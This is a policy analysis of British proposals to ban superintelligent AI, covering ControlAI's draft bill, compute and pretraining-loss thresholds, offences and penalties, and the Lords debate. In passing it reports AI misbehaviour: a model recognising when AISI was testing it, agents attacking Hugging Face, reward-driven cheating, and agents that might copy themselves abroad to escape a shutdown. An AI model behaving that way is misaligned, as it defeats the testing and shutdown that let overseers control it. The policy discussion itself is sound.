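ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft of the measure that Alex Sobel took up, defines superintelligence without comparing it to people. Clause 2 defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Under clause 3, such a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they do their jobs. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

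A definition of this kind is based directly on the reason for a ban. It covers any system that could disable the country's defences, even one that fails a picture puzzle, so there is no need to rank unrelated abilities such as writing poetry or interpreting images. It also excludes a system that is brilliant at chemistry but has no means of harming the state.

Clause 3 is broader than its supporters describe. Sobel, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, writes that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could wield. But the clause does not require the system to act on its own or to defeat all four authorities. Its verbs are also joined by "or", so getting round one authority may be enough if the damage is serious. A specialised hacking program that a hostile state used to shut down police communications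 would arguably qualify, though nobody would call it superintelligent.

Whether a system counts as a superintelligence also depends on the strength of the defences. If the police repaired their computers, the hacking program might cease to be a superintelligence even though its code hadn't changed. An international version would have to specify whose authorities count, since a system that the British army could contain might overwhelm a smaller country.

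Clause 3 does not settle the case of the laboratory model. Being able to prove theorems and design experiments is not enough to defeat a police force, but the same general ability might also make the model a formidable hacker. Assessors could not safely test it against real armed forces, so they would have to test narrower skills and infer from the results whether it could defeat them. ControlAI's draft goes on to list such skills.

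### Precursors

Clauses 4 to 6 divide what the draft calls precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". The bill gives a general description of each category, and the home secretary must name certain items in regulations and may add more.

The resource the home secretary must name is compute, which clause 4 defines as the capacity to run calculations on chips designed or set up mainly for AI. The definition contains no number. The draft would require large suppliers to report who is using their chips, but would not cap how much compute anyone may use.

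Clause 5 lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed drones. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where the human part is "nominal or perfunctory", or where people merely supply resources or carry out the system's instructions. The requirement is sensible because it separates a program that helps a banker move money from one that moves money for purposes it has worked out on its own.

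The draft's restrictions apply to any "material improvement" in one of these skills, meaning an increase that an expert in testing AI would consider meaningful. The definition sets no minimum skill level, so a model that was very poor at hacking last year and is mediocre this year has improved materially, even if it is nowhere near superintelligence.

The skills are also hard to isolate. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in software, and so at hacking into it. The draft accounts for this by requiring the home secretary to deal with other abilities that bring "transferable gains" in the listed ones. But programming is among the most valuable uses of AI, and defenders also need hacking skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. A strict reading of the draft would cover much of ordinary AI development, while a lenient one would let the dangerous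 skills grow along with the useful ones.

The draft names only one accelerant, automated AI research and development. Clause 6 describes it as the aim of enabling AI systems, "acting with material autonomy", to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. Examples include choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data and designing chips. A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

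This part of the draft comes closest to covering the laboratory model. The model does much of its maker's research, so "a substantial extent" is easy to show, and its trouble with pictures is irrelevant. Mathematics is not one of the four listed skills, so they can't be used to decide whether the draft covers the model until somebody tests it for them.

Yet the company would have a defence, because the model lacks material autonomy if an employee approves its plans before each stage. Clause 5 disregards a human role that is nominal or perfunctory, but clause 6 has no such rule, so the company might stay within the law even if the employee approved every plan without reading it. A court could decide that this does not count as approval. The drafters would do better to add clause 5's safeguard to clause 6 and to correct the sub-clause on material autonomy, which currently refers to itself.

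### Limits on compute

Officials would avoid these arguments if they used a numerical limit. Treaty drafters most often choose the amount of computation in a training run, because developers know it in advance and inspectors might be able to check it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty that would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would carry them out under supervision. The treaty would not control the size of runs below 10^22 FLOP, and people could go on using most existing AI.

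These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures. They argue that nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous while setting it too low would merely be expensive. That is reasonable if one shares their view of the danger. Their limit is also far below superintelligence, and was below the best models available when they set it.

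Any fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Matching a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then take about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. A few months later it would take less than 10^22, and nobody would need permission. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' normal progress. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

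Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem already exists. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A limit of 10^26 FLOP, which might have sounded strict, would have allowed most of those models.

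Whether the treaty would have stopped the laboratory model depends on where the limit is set. A limit of 10^24 would almost certainly have prevented the company from training it, while a limit of 10^26 might not have. In both cases the company could tell before training began whether the model was allowed, which it couldn't do under any of the verbal definitions. But the number only describes how the company made the model and doesn't measure what the model can do.

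### Perplexity and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the result of training instead of the effort. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

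Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a vast quantity of text. To test it, researchers take text that it has never seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each fragment that actually came next. For N fragments, the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

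and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished computer code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss, or prediction error, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability its models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

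That may not be far away. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a company finds a way to train a better model with fewer chips, the compute figure falls but the loss still reflects the improvement. Perplexity can also be measured early, before the company has spent months turning the raw model into a product. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

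Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it takes no account of the second stage of building a model, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers and so teaches the model to reason, write programs and carry out long tasks. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the results:

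| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit of 0.90 would have stopped it and allowed the more capable o3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have barely constrained OpenAI while it taught its models to reason.

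Kaplan also warned that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on pretraining would drive them towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that he thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible, since rewarding a model for its score also teaches it to cheat. Each company tests on its own private code, so 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' figures are falling, but not the levels.

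These objections show that loss can't be the only limit, but Pachocki had not proposed that it should be. He wanted other measurements beside it, and Kaplan named some that might work: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is very close to clause 6 of ControlAI's draft. The company and the campaigners both think this speed-up matters, though the company wants to track it and the campaigners want to ban it.

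If the laboratory model belonged to OpenAI, the model's mathematics would suggest a loss of about 0.76 or lower. A limit of 0.80 would have stopped it, but a limit of 0.70 might not have. If the model belonged to anyone else, it could not be placed on OpenAI's scale.

### Too late or too early

Lord Hunt seems to want to stop only superintelligence itself and leave everything short of it alone. That line is hard to draw in advance. The definitions that describe superintelligence best, by comparison with people or by danger, both concern what a finished system can do, so a system can't be tested against them until somebody has built it.

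Developers also cannot reliably predict the result. When OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Testing afterwards is imperfect too. When OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture, they saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. That good outcome depended on people still being able to switch the model off. With a true superintelligence, developers might discover too late that it had crossed the line.

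Scher and colleagues also argue for halting progress early, before AI can automate AI research. Until a dangerous system exists, a treaty only has to control training. Once one exists, governments must also control everyone who could run a copy, which is far more intrusive. If the system can do AI research, it may also find more efficient methods that make limits on hardware obsolete.

By December 2026 the leading companies were already well into that territory. A line drawn there would require them to change how they work now, and perhaps to withdraw tools their researchers use every day. A low compute limit would have a similar effect, since it would forbid the next generation of ordinary commercial models along with anything more alarming.

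The draft bill uses clause 3 to state what the ban is for and a set of precursors to trigger action in time. This is probably the right structure. Parliament and the public must be able to understand the definition of the ban's purpose, while an inspector must be able to establish whether a trigger has been met before a system is finished. Officials will have to revise the triggers often. Automated research is the best trigger proposed so far, because it directly affects how quickly the danger could grow and does not depend on a list of human abilities. Compute and loss are useful supporting evidence.

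But this structure changes what Lord Hunt is asking for. His article presents the moratorium as a halt to something that does not yet exist, with little effect on existing useful AI. A moratorium with workable triggers would first restrict research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are doing today, and ministers would have to defend it as a restriction on current research.

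## Writing a ban into British law

Lord Hunt wants Britain to lead the world towards a moratorium, but he does not propose a British law to begin it. The ASI Bill is the most detailed attempt at such a law. It would criminalise building superintelligence or automating AI research in the United Kingdom, and would require ministers to seek a treaty extending the ban to other countries. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft it, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step towards an international agreement.

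### Progress in Parliament

Alex Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. If the House agrees, the bill has its first reading, which is a formality. The MP then names a Friday for the second reading, when the Commons first debates whether the bill should proceed.

Most of these bills get no further. Few Fridays are available, and the MPs who came top in a ballot at the start of the session have priority. When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single shout of "Object" stops a bill. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs blocking the Bank of England (Inflation Targets) Bill, among others, in this way. The House postponed it to September, and sixteen months later a bill of the same name was still waiting for a second reading. Ministers, by contrast,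 control most of the Commons timetable. Every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*.

Bills without government support usually stall, as an earlier bill to regulate AI did. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced it in the Lords on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no activity after that day.

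Sobel named 13 November 2026 for his bill's second reading, but it did not take place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's, and gives no reason. Sponsors often postpone their bills, and the Commons cannot debate a bill until it has been printed, which may be why Sobel's was not listed. Parallel Parliament notes that a bill at this stage may have only a title and a summary.

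The only public text appears to be ControlAI's draft. Stan calls Sobel's bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while the draft's title adds the word "Security", but the stated purpose is in the same words. Sobel could still change the clauses before Parliament prints them. The government opposes the bill, so it has almost no chance of becoming law in this session. Its clauses matter more as a proposal that a later government could adopt in whole or in part.

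### The offences

Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to develop superintelligence or help someone else develop it, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Intentional help includes any work to automate AI research and any work designed to improve one of the bill's four "precursor" skills, such as hacking. A company could therefore commit the offence without trying to build a superintelligence.

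Clause 8 explains recklessness. If, for example, a developer trained a general-purpose model and found that it had become meaningfully better at hacking, the court would presume a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. If the developer had also broken the government's rules on precautions, and the breach was connected with the risk, that would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

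A developer could not defend itself against a charge of intentional development by showing that it meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary safety code. In judging recklessness, the court would have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those designed to manage a superintelligence's risks rather than prevent its creation. So a company that had found a way to build superintelligence safely could still be guilty of building it. Lord Hunt's article variously proposes a prohibition, a moratorium and a requirement for safeguards, and ControlAI has chosen a prohibition. The draft contains no licensing scheme and no conditions for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law to allow development.

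Under clause 9, deploying or operating a superintelligence is also an offence. Clause 14 makes automated AI research an offence whether or not anyone can show a link to superintelligence.

Clause 13 instead aims to stop dangerous skills from emerging in ordinary models. The home secretary must set precautions for developers, including filtering out training data that teaches the precursor skills and making sure that training does not reward them. Before making these rules, the home secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them and why the rules go no further than necessary. The home secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. This standard is demanding but sensible, given how quickly the technology changes.

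| Clause | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing superintelligence, or helping to, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment; for a company, a fine based on turnover |
| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | As for clause 7 |
| 13 | Failing to take the required precautions | A fine that the home secretary would set in regulations |
| 14 | Automating AI research | As for clause 7 |
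| 19 | Giving false information or destroying records to conceal something | Two years' imprisonment, a fine or both |
| 30 | Obstructing inspectors, or disobeying a notice or direction | Two years' imprisonment, a fine or both |

### Penalties

The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore pay up to £1 billion. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures.

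If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The same company's average daily turnover is about £27.4 million (£10 billion divided by 365), so the daily fine could reach about £1.37 million, or another £500 million over a year.

After a conviction for developing or operating superintelligence, the court would also have to confiscate any relevant model, training data, code and hardware, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. A company could easily lose work worth more than the fine.

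Large corporate groups could exploit a gap in the draft, which bases the fine on the turnover of the "person" convicted and has no rule for adding up the turnover of companies under common ownership. If a court convicted only a British subsidiary, it might count only that subsidiary's revenue. For a group as large as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, this could reduce the maximum fine by tens of billions of pounds.

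Employees are also at risk, because Clause 22 treats anyone who takes part in another person's offence as having committed it too. To escape conviction, an employee must show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who suspected what a project was for would fail the second test, even if a manager had told them to carry on. The judge would consider the engineer's seniority and cooperation only when passing sentence.

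The draft requires the home secretary to create a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution, and another for whistleblowers. The home secretary has six months from Royal Assent to do this, but the Act comes into force after three. For up to three months, an engineer who reported an accidental breakthrough could be admitting a serious crime with no protection.

The penalty clauses also contain mistakes. Clause 20 sets the fine for developers who ignore the required precautions, but it refers to clause 13(7), which covers the home secretary's duty to review the assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 18 refers to a clause 14(1) that doesn't exist. Parliamentary drafters could correct these mistakes quickly, and would need to because courts read criminal statutes strictly.

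### Inspections and emergency powers

The government would need to know who has large amounts of computing power. Clause 12 lets the home secretary designate large suppliers of AI computing capacity and requires a published register of them. Each designated supplier would have to keep a list of its customers, how much capacity each one uses and, so far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. It would also have to report regularly on its total capacity and the share taken by its biggest customers. Any supplier, large or small, would have to tell the government if it suspected that a customer was breaking the law.

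This is the least controversial part of the bill. It would affect a small number of companies that already know their customers and bill them for what they use. A register would be useful even to a government that wanted only to track AI development. However, customers could misdescribe their work, and the register would not include capacity that a British company rents abroad.

Clause 25 would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and require a developer to let them test an AI system. They could also forbid the developer to watch the test or record its contents, which would stop the company from training its next model to pass the same test. A model could still recognise that it was being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra often did when AISI examined it.

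Clause 26 would allow a suspension notice if the home secretary reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law or was likely to, and that this could contribute to the development of superintelligence. The notice could order the developer to stop an activity or switch off particular equipment. A different notice under clause 27 would prohibit a developer from deleting evidence.

Clause 29 goes further, because it would apply even if the developer had done nothing wrong. The home secretary could issue an emergency direction if a system's skill in hacking, for example, had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months. The home secretary could renew it as often as necessary, but would have to review the evidence and give Parliament written reasons each time.

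This provision is the closest thing in the draft to the moratorium Lord Hunt calls for in his headline, since it would allow a pause that lasted only as long as the danger did. Ministers might be able to use it before superintelligence exists, because a home secretary could already plausibly argue from AISI's results on cyberattacks that models are approaching a dangerous level.

The safeguards on these powers are uneven. A suspension notice, which depends on suspected lawbreaking, has no maximum length and needs no report to Parliament, so a minister who wanted to avoid scrutiny might prefer it to an emergency direction. The draft gives developers no right to appeal to a tribunal against either measure. They could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which judges usually consider whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the minister was right. That may be tolerable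 for an emergency direction lasting a few weeks, but a company facing a long suspension should be able to challenge the evidence.

Some MPs want similar powers without a ban. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came out on 18 November, five days after the date Sobel had named. It identifies several gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to gain access to models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a "power to stop". Parts of ControlAI's draft would fill these gaps, and Parliament could pass those parts without making superintelligence a crime.

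### What would become illegal now

Clause 14 of the bill would probably outlaw much of the ordinary work at a frontier AI company if that work took place in Britain. The draft forbids deliberately handing a substantial share of research to AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

A company could easily maintain the defence that people approve each stage when an agent writes code for an experiment a scientist has designed. That would be much harder when thousands of agents are choosing and running experiments overnight. To comply, the company would have to slow its agents to the speed at which people could check their plans. ControlAI might well regard that as a success, because it would put people back in control of the process that worries AISI most.

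The ban has no minimum project size. A doctoral student in Leeds might set an AI agent to improve a small model that recognises birdsong. Overnight, the agent could choose a training method, test it and try another without asking the student. This would be AI research by an AI system that had chosen its own methods, and the student would have set it up on purpose. The student could argue that such a small project does not count as research "to a substantial extent", but it is unclear from the draft whether that phrase refers to the scale of the research or to the AI's share of it. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such a case, but a criminal law should not rely on them to ignore conduct it plainly covers.

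Clause 7 could cause trouble for people who test AI for danger. To find out how good a model might become at hacking, evaluators sometimes train it further in hacking and measure the result. This training is designed to improve a precursor skill, and the draft makes no exception for safety research. The draft also applies to the Crown, so AISI would need to be careful about its experiments, as would any intelligence agency that trained an AI to break into computers. An exemption for authorised testing in secure conditions would solve the problem.

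Ordinary training runs would come under the rules on recklessness. At the pace AISI has measured, nearly every new frontier model is meaningfully better at hacking than the one before, and so would trigger the presumption of substantial risk. A developer would probably be safe from prosecution if it followed the required precautions, and in serious danger of it otherwise. The home secretary's regulations would therefore matter more than anything in the Act. Strict regulations could stop the development of general-purpose models in Britain, while weak ones might do little more than add paperwork.

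The home secretary would also control when the ban on automated research began. The draft sets no deadline for making the regulations that must set the start date, and until ministers made them, nobody could commit the offence in clause 14. A government that disliked the policy could leave the most important part of the Act unused for months, though it would risk a court challenge.

ControlAI generally answers worries about scope by saying that it wants to stop superintelligence and keep useful AI. In its campaign statement, quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, it praises specialised systems for science and medicine because they "boost growth, innovation, and public services". The draft partly reflects this. A program that reads X-rays has none of the four precursor skills, and clause 13 requires the burden on each developer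 to be proportionate to the risk. But the ban on automated research has no exception for specialised AI. The draft lists chip design as a form of automated AI research, even though an autonomous system that designed better chips for AI would be as specialised as one that reads X-rays.

Developers already face some legal risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found a range of circumstances in which businesses could be liable for harm done by AI even if they did not intend it. Laura Gallagher, one of the firm's lawyers, says organisations will not be able to escape responsibility by "simply blaming the technology when things go wrong". This kind of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and it does not require a definition of superintelligence. But victims can sue only after the harm has happened, which would be too late in the kind of disaster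 the campaigners fear.

### Work outside Britain

Most frontier training takes place abroad, mainly in the United States and China, and the draft would not stop it. Under clause 38, work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom is not by itself an offence.

Work that crosses borders is harder to classify. Under the draft, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in Britain. If Google DeepMind's researchers in London designed a training run and chose its methods, and computers in America carried it out, a court could easily decide that a substantial part of the work happened in London. Executives in California who directed the London researchers could also be liable, because clause 38 covers people who direct or materially influence work in Britain from elsewhere.

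Google DeepMind would be the company most affected, since its headquarters are in London while those of Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco. If its staff faced a possible life sentence, it would probably relocate at least its work on automated research and its most capable general models. It would have to move the people who design the models, since moving only the computers would not help, and its parent company already has research offices in California. Some employees would refuse to go, and the disruption might slow the company for a while. After that, the same research would continue under another country's laws, and Britain would have lost jobs, tax revenue and some of its influence over a leading developer.

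The draft bans the use of a superintelligence in Britain, but not the use of a lesser model built abroad by automating AI research. A British hospital could therefore lawfully buy and use such a model, even though building it the same way in Britain would be a crime.

According to Pinsent Masons, Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence developed inside Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". His bill would reduce that danger, but ControlAI believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction. If that is right, moving the work from London to California would protect nobody, and a British ban would be worth having mainly if it helped to bring about bans elsewhere.

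A British ban might modestly help to persuade other countries. Britain would find it awkward to ask them to give up something it still allowed at home, and foreign legislators could copy a tested law more easily than a campaign group's draft. Pinsent Masons say that ControlAI is working on similar bans with legislators in other countries, and an American bill already threatens offending companies with what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office calls "the corporate death penalty". But Britain would give up its own development before securing anything in return. A government that expected hard bargaining might prefer to pass the law but bring it into force only when certain other countries had done the same. ControlAI's draft has no such condition.

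### The duty to seek a treaty

Clause 32 would oblige the home secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and enforcement. The treaty should also allow new members to join later and let existing ones take measures to persuade countries that stay out. Clause 33 would require Britain to host or co-host a meeting of ministers at least once every six months.

The draft requires the home secretary to engage the governments of Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). It does not name China, though the home secretary could add it. Starting with allies makes sense when the discussions involve secret intelligence about AI systems, but the omission is strange because a treaty without China would not be the worldwide prohibition that clause 32 describes. It is also odd to give the job to the home secretary,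 since the Foreign Office usually leads Britain's negotiations.

No court could force other countries to agree, and judges would be reluctant to decide whether ministers had tried hard enough, so the duty would work mainly through publicity. Clause 35 requires an annual report to Parliament on the steps taken, and the first report must set out Britain's negotiating aims and the forums it might use. Ministers told Lord Hunt less than that when he asked about their plans in January. Two ministerial meetings a year would also be more frequent than the AI summits, which governments have held four times in a little over two years.

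Ministers can open negotiations and call meetings without an Act of Parliament, and Andy Burnham's call on 30 November for countries to agree that people must keep control of AI was a step towards doing so. His principle is much weaker than a ban, since a company could accept it and carry on building superintelligence. An Act, however, would make it harder for a later prime minister to drop the subject. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill might not deliver an international agreement "on its own", but would compel the government to reckon with the danger.

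### The kill-switch amendment

Sobel has also worked with ControlAI on a smaller measure with better prospects. He proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced to protect important computer networks. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ministers could order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

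The amendment has an advantage over his ban because it would change a bill that ministers want to pass. Private members' bills die when a parliamentary session ends, but the Commons carried the cyber bill over into the new session, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) shows. In his PoliticsHome article, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the kill switch in the autumn, which suggests that MPs had not adopted it. Lord Hunt and many of ControlAI's other supporters sit in the Lords and could propose it, though the Commons could then remove it.

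A kill switch would not make any research illegal. Companies could keep building more capable systems, and the government could intervene if one went wrong in a British data centre. The switch would be less precise than the ban's emergency directions, which could stop one developer's system and leave the rest of the data centre running. Many businesses and public services may share a data centre, so ministers would hesitate to switch one off.

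They would also need to know about the emergency in time, and OpenAI did not when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If the agents had first copied themselves to computers in other countries, turning off the computers in Britain would not have stopped them. Sobel accepts that the power has limits, which is why he wants a ban too. But a kill switch could become law before anyone agrees on whether to halt AI development, and it would be useful in an accident involving systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

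## Persuading Parliament and the government

Lord Hunt's proposal depends on ministers, who control most legislation and conduct Britain's negotiations. During 2026 he and other parliamentarians put the case to them in questions, debates, letters and committee reports. By December the government had accepted much of his account of the danger, but it had not agreed to ask anyone to stop developing superintelligence.

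### Lord Hunt's debate in January

On 26 January Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, replied that people were still debating what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable. She said AISI would help the government spot "pathways towards" superintelligence, and that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use". The exchange appears on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

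Under that policy, the medicines regulator deals with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model while a company is building it. Lord Hunt objected that there were "no barriers to the development" of superintelligence and urged the government to talk to other countries about safety controls.

Westminster Brief records that, in the same exchange, a peer asked for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. The minister answered that AISI already worked with other research institutes on the implications for society. Speakers later credited the idea of a commission to Baroness Harding, who had in mind the Warnock committee's work on human embryos.

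Lord Hunt's own debate followed on 29 January. He told the House that he was "no Luddite", and asked ministers to think through the need for a moratorium and for an international agreement. Nine other members then made short speeches, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces with the minister's reply. Four favoured a halt and five did not, although nobody denied that superintelligence could be dangerous.

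Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international rules "frankly, our only hope", however hard they would be to agree and enforce. He argued that even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on AI companies, because an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before its planes carry passengers and AI companies face no such requirement. The risk figures themselves are less comparable, since engineers estimate the risk of a crash from long records of parts and flights, whereas the figures for AI are opinions.

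The Bishop of Hereford reached the same conclusion on theological grounds. He said good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and doubted that anyone could capture these in an algorithm. Until people could build such virtues into machines, "with the protections to shut them down safely", he thought an international moratorium was the only safe course. This is a stricter condition for ending a halt than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because nobody has a test for wisdom, whereas engineers can test whether a system shuts down when told to.

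Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, accused the government of a "wait and see" approach. She wanted it to recognise the risk of extinction as a national security priority and to seek "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations", perhaps starting in the Commonwealth. To show that serious harm had already begun, she cited a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which one of Anthropic's models had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. But people directed that attack using an ordinary frontier model, so a moratorium on superintelligence alone would not have prevented it.

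Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat and co-chair of Parliament's all-party group on AI for the past nine years, addressed government policy most directly. He said that ministers regulate the use of AI rather than its development, and that this approach "fails fundamentally" with superintelligence because regulators can't control how people use a system that nobody can control. He also reminded ministers that they had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since published neither a consultation nor a draft law.

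### The objections

The five doubters disagreed with Lord Hunt for different reasons, and some of their reasons have lasted better than others.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term. She said that while Donald Trump was president, the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She proposed that Britain instead require researchers to tell the government how far they had got, and companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Her objection would no longer apply if Trump left office or changed his mind.

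Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable", but did not explain why in the four minutes he had. If he is right, the objection is more serious than Neville-Jones's, because a change of president would not remove it. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving AISI a basis in law and on compelling companies to open their models for safety testing, which they do only by voluntary agreement.

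Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, said that moratoriums "will not work". He preferred to set national limits and cooperate with countries that had already begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia. He feared losing medical discoveries, and gave the example of AI that predicts how proteins fold. This was a poor example, because Lord Hunt's halt would not affect a specialised program such as AlphaFold. A stronger argument would have been that more capable general systems might make discoveries that specialised ones cannot.

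Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, objected on principle. He hoped the minister would confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress the development of ASI", because inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in human nature. But Britain already limits what scientists may do with human embryos, as Lord Hunt had just reminded the House, and few people regard that as an attack on inquiry. Stevenson's practical worry was better founded. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was struggling with its duties under the Online Safety Act, and he could not see how it would cope with superintelligence as well.

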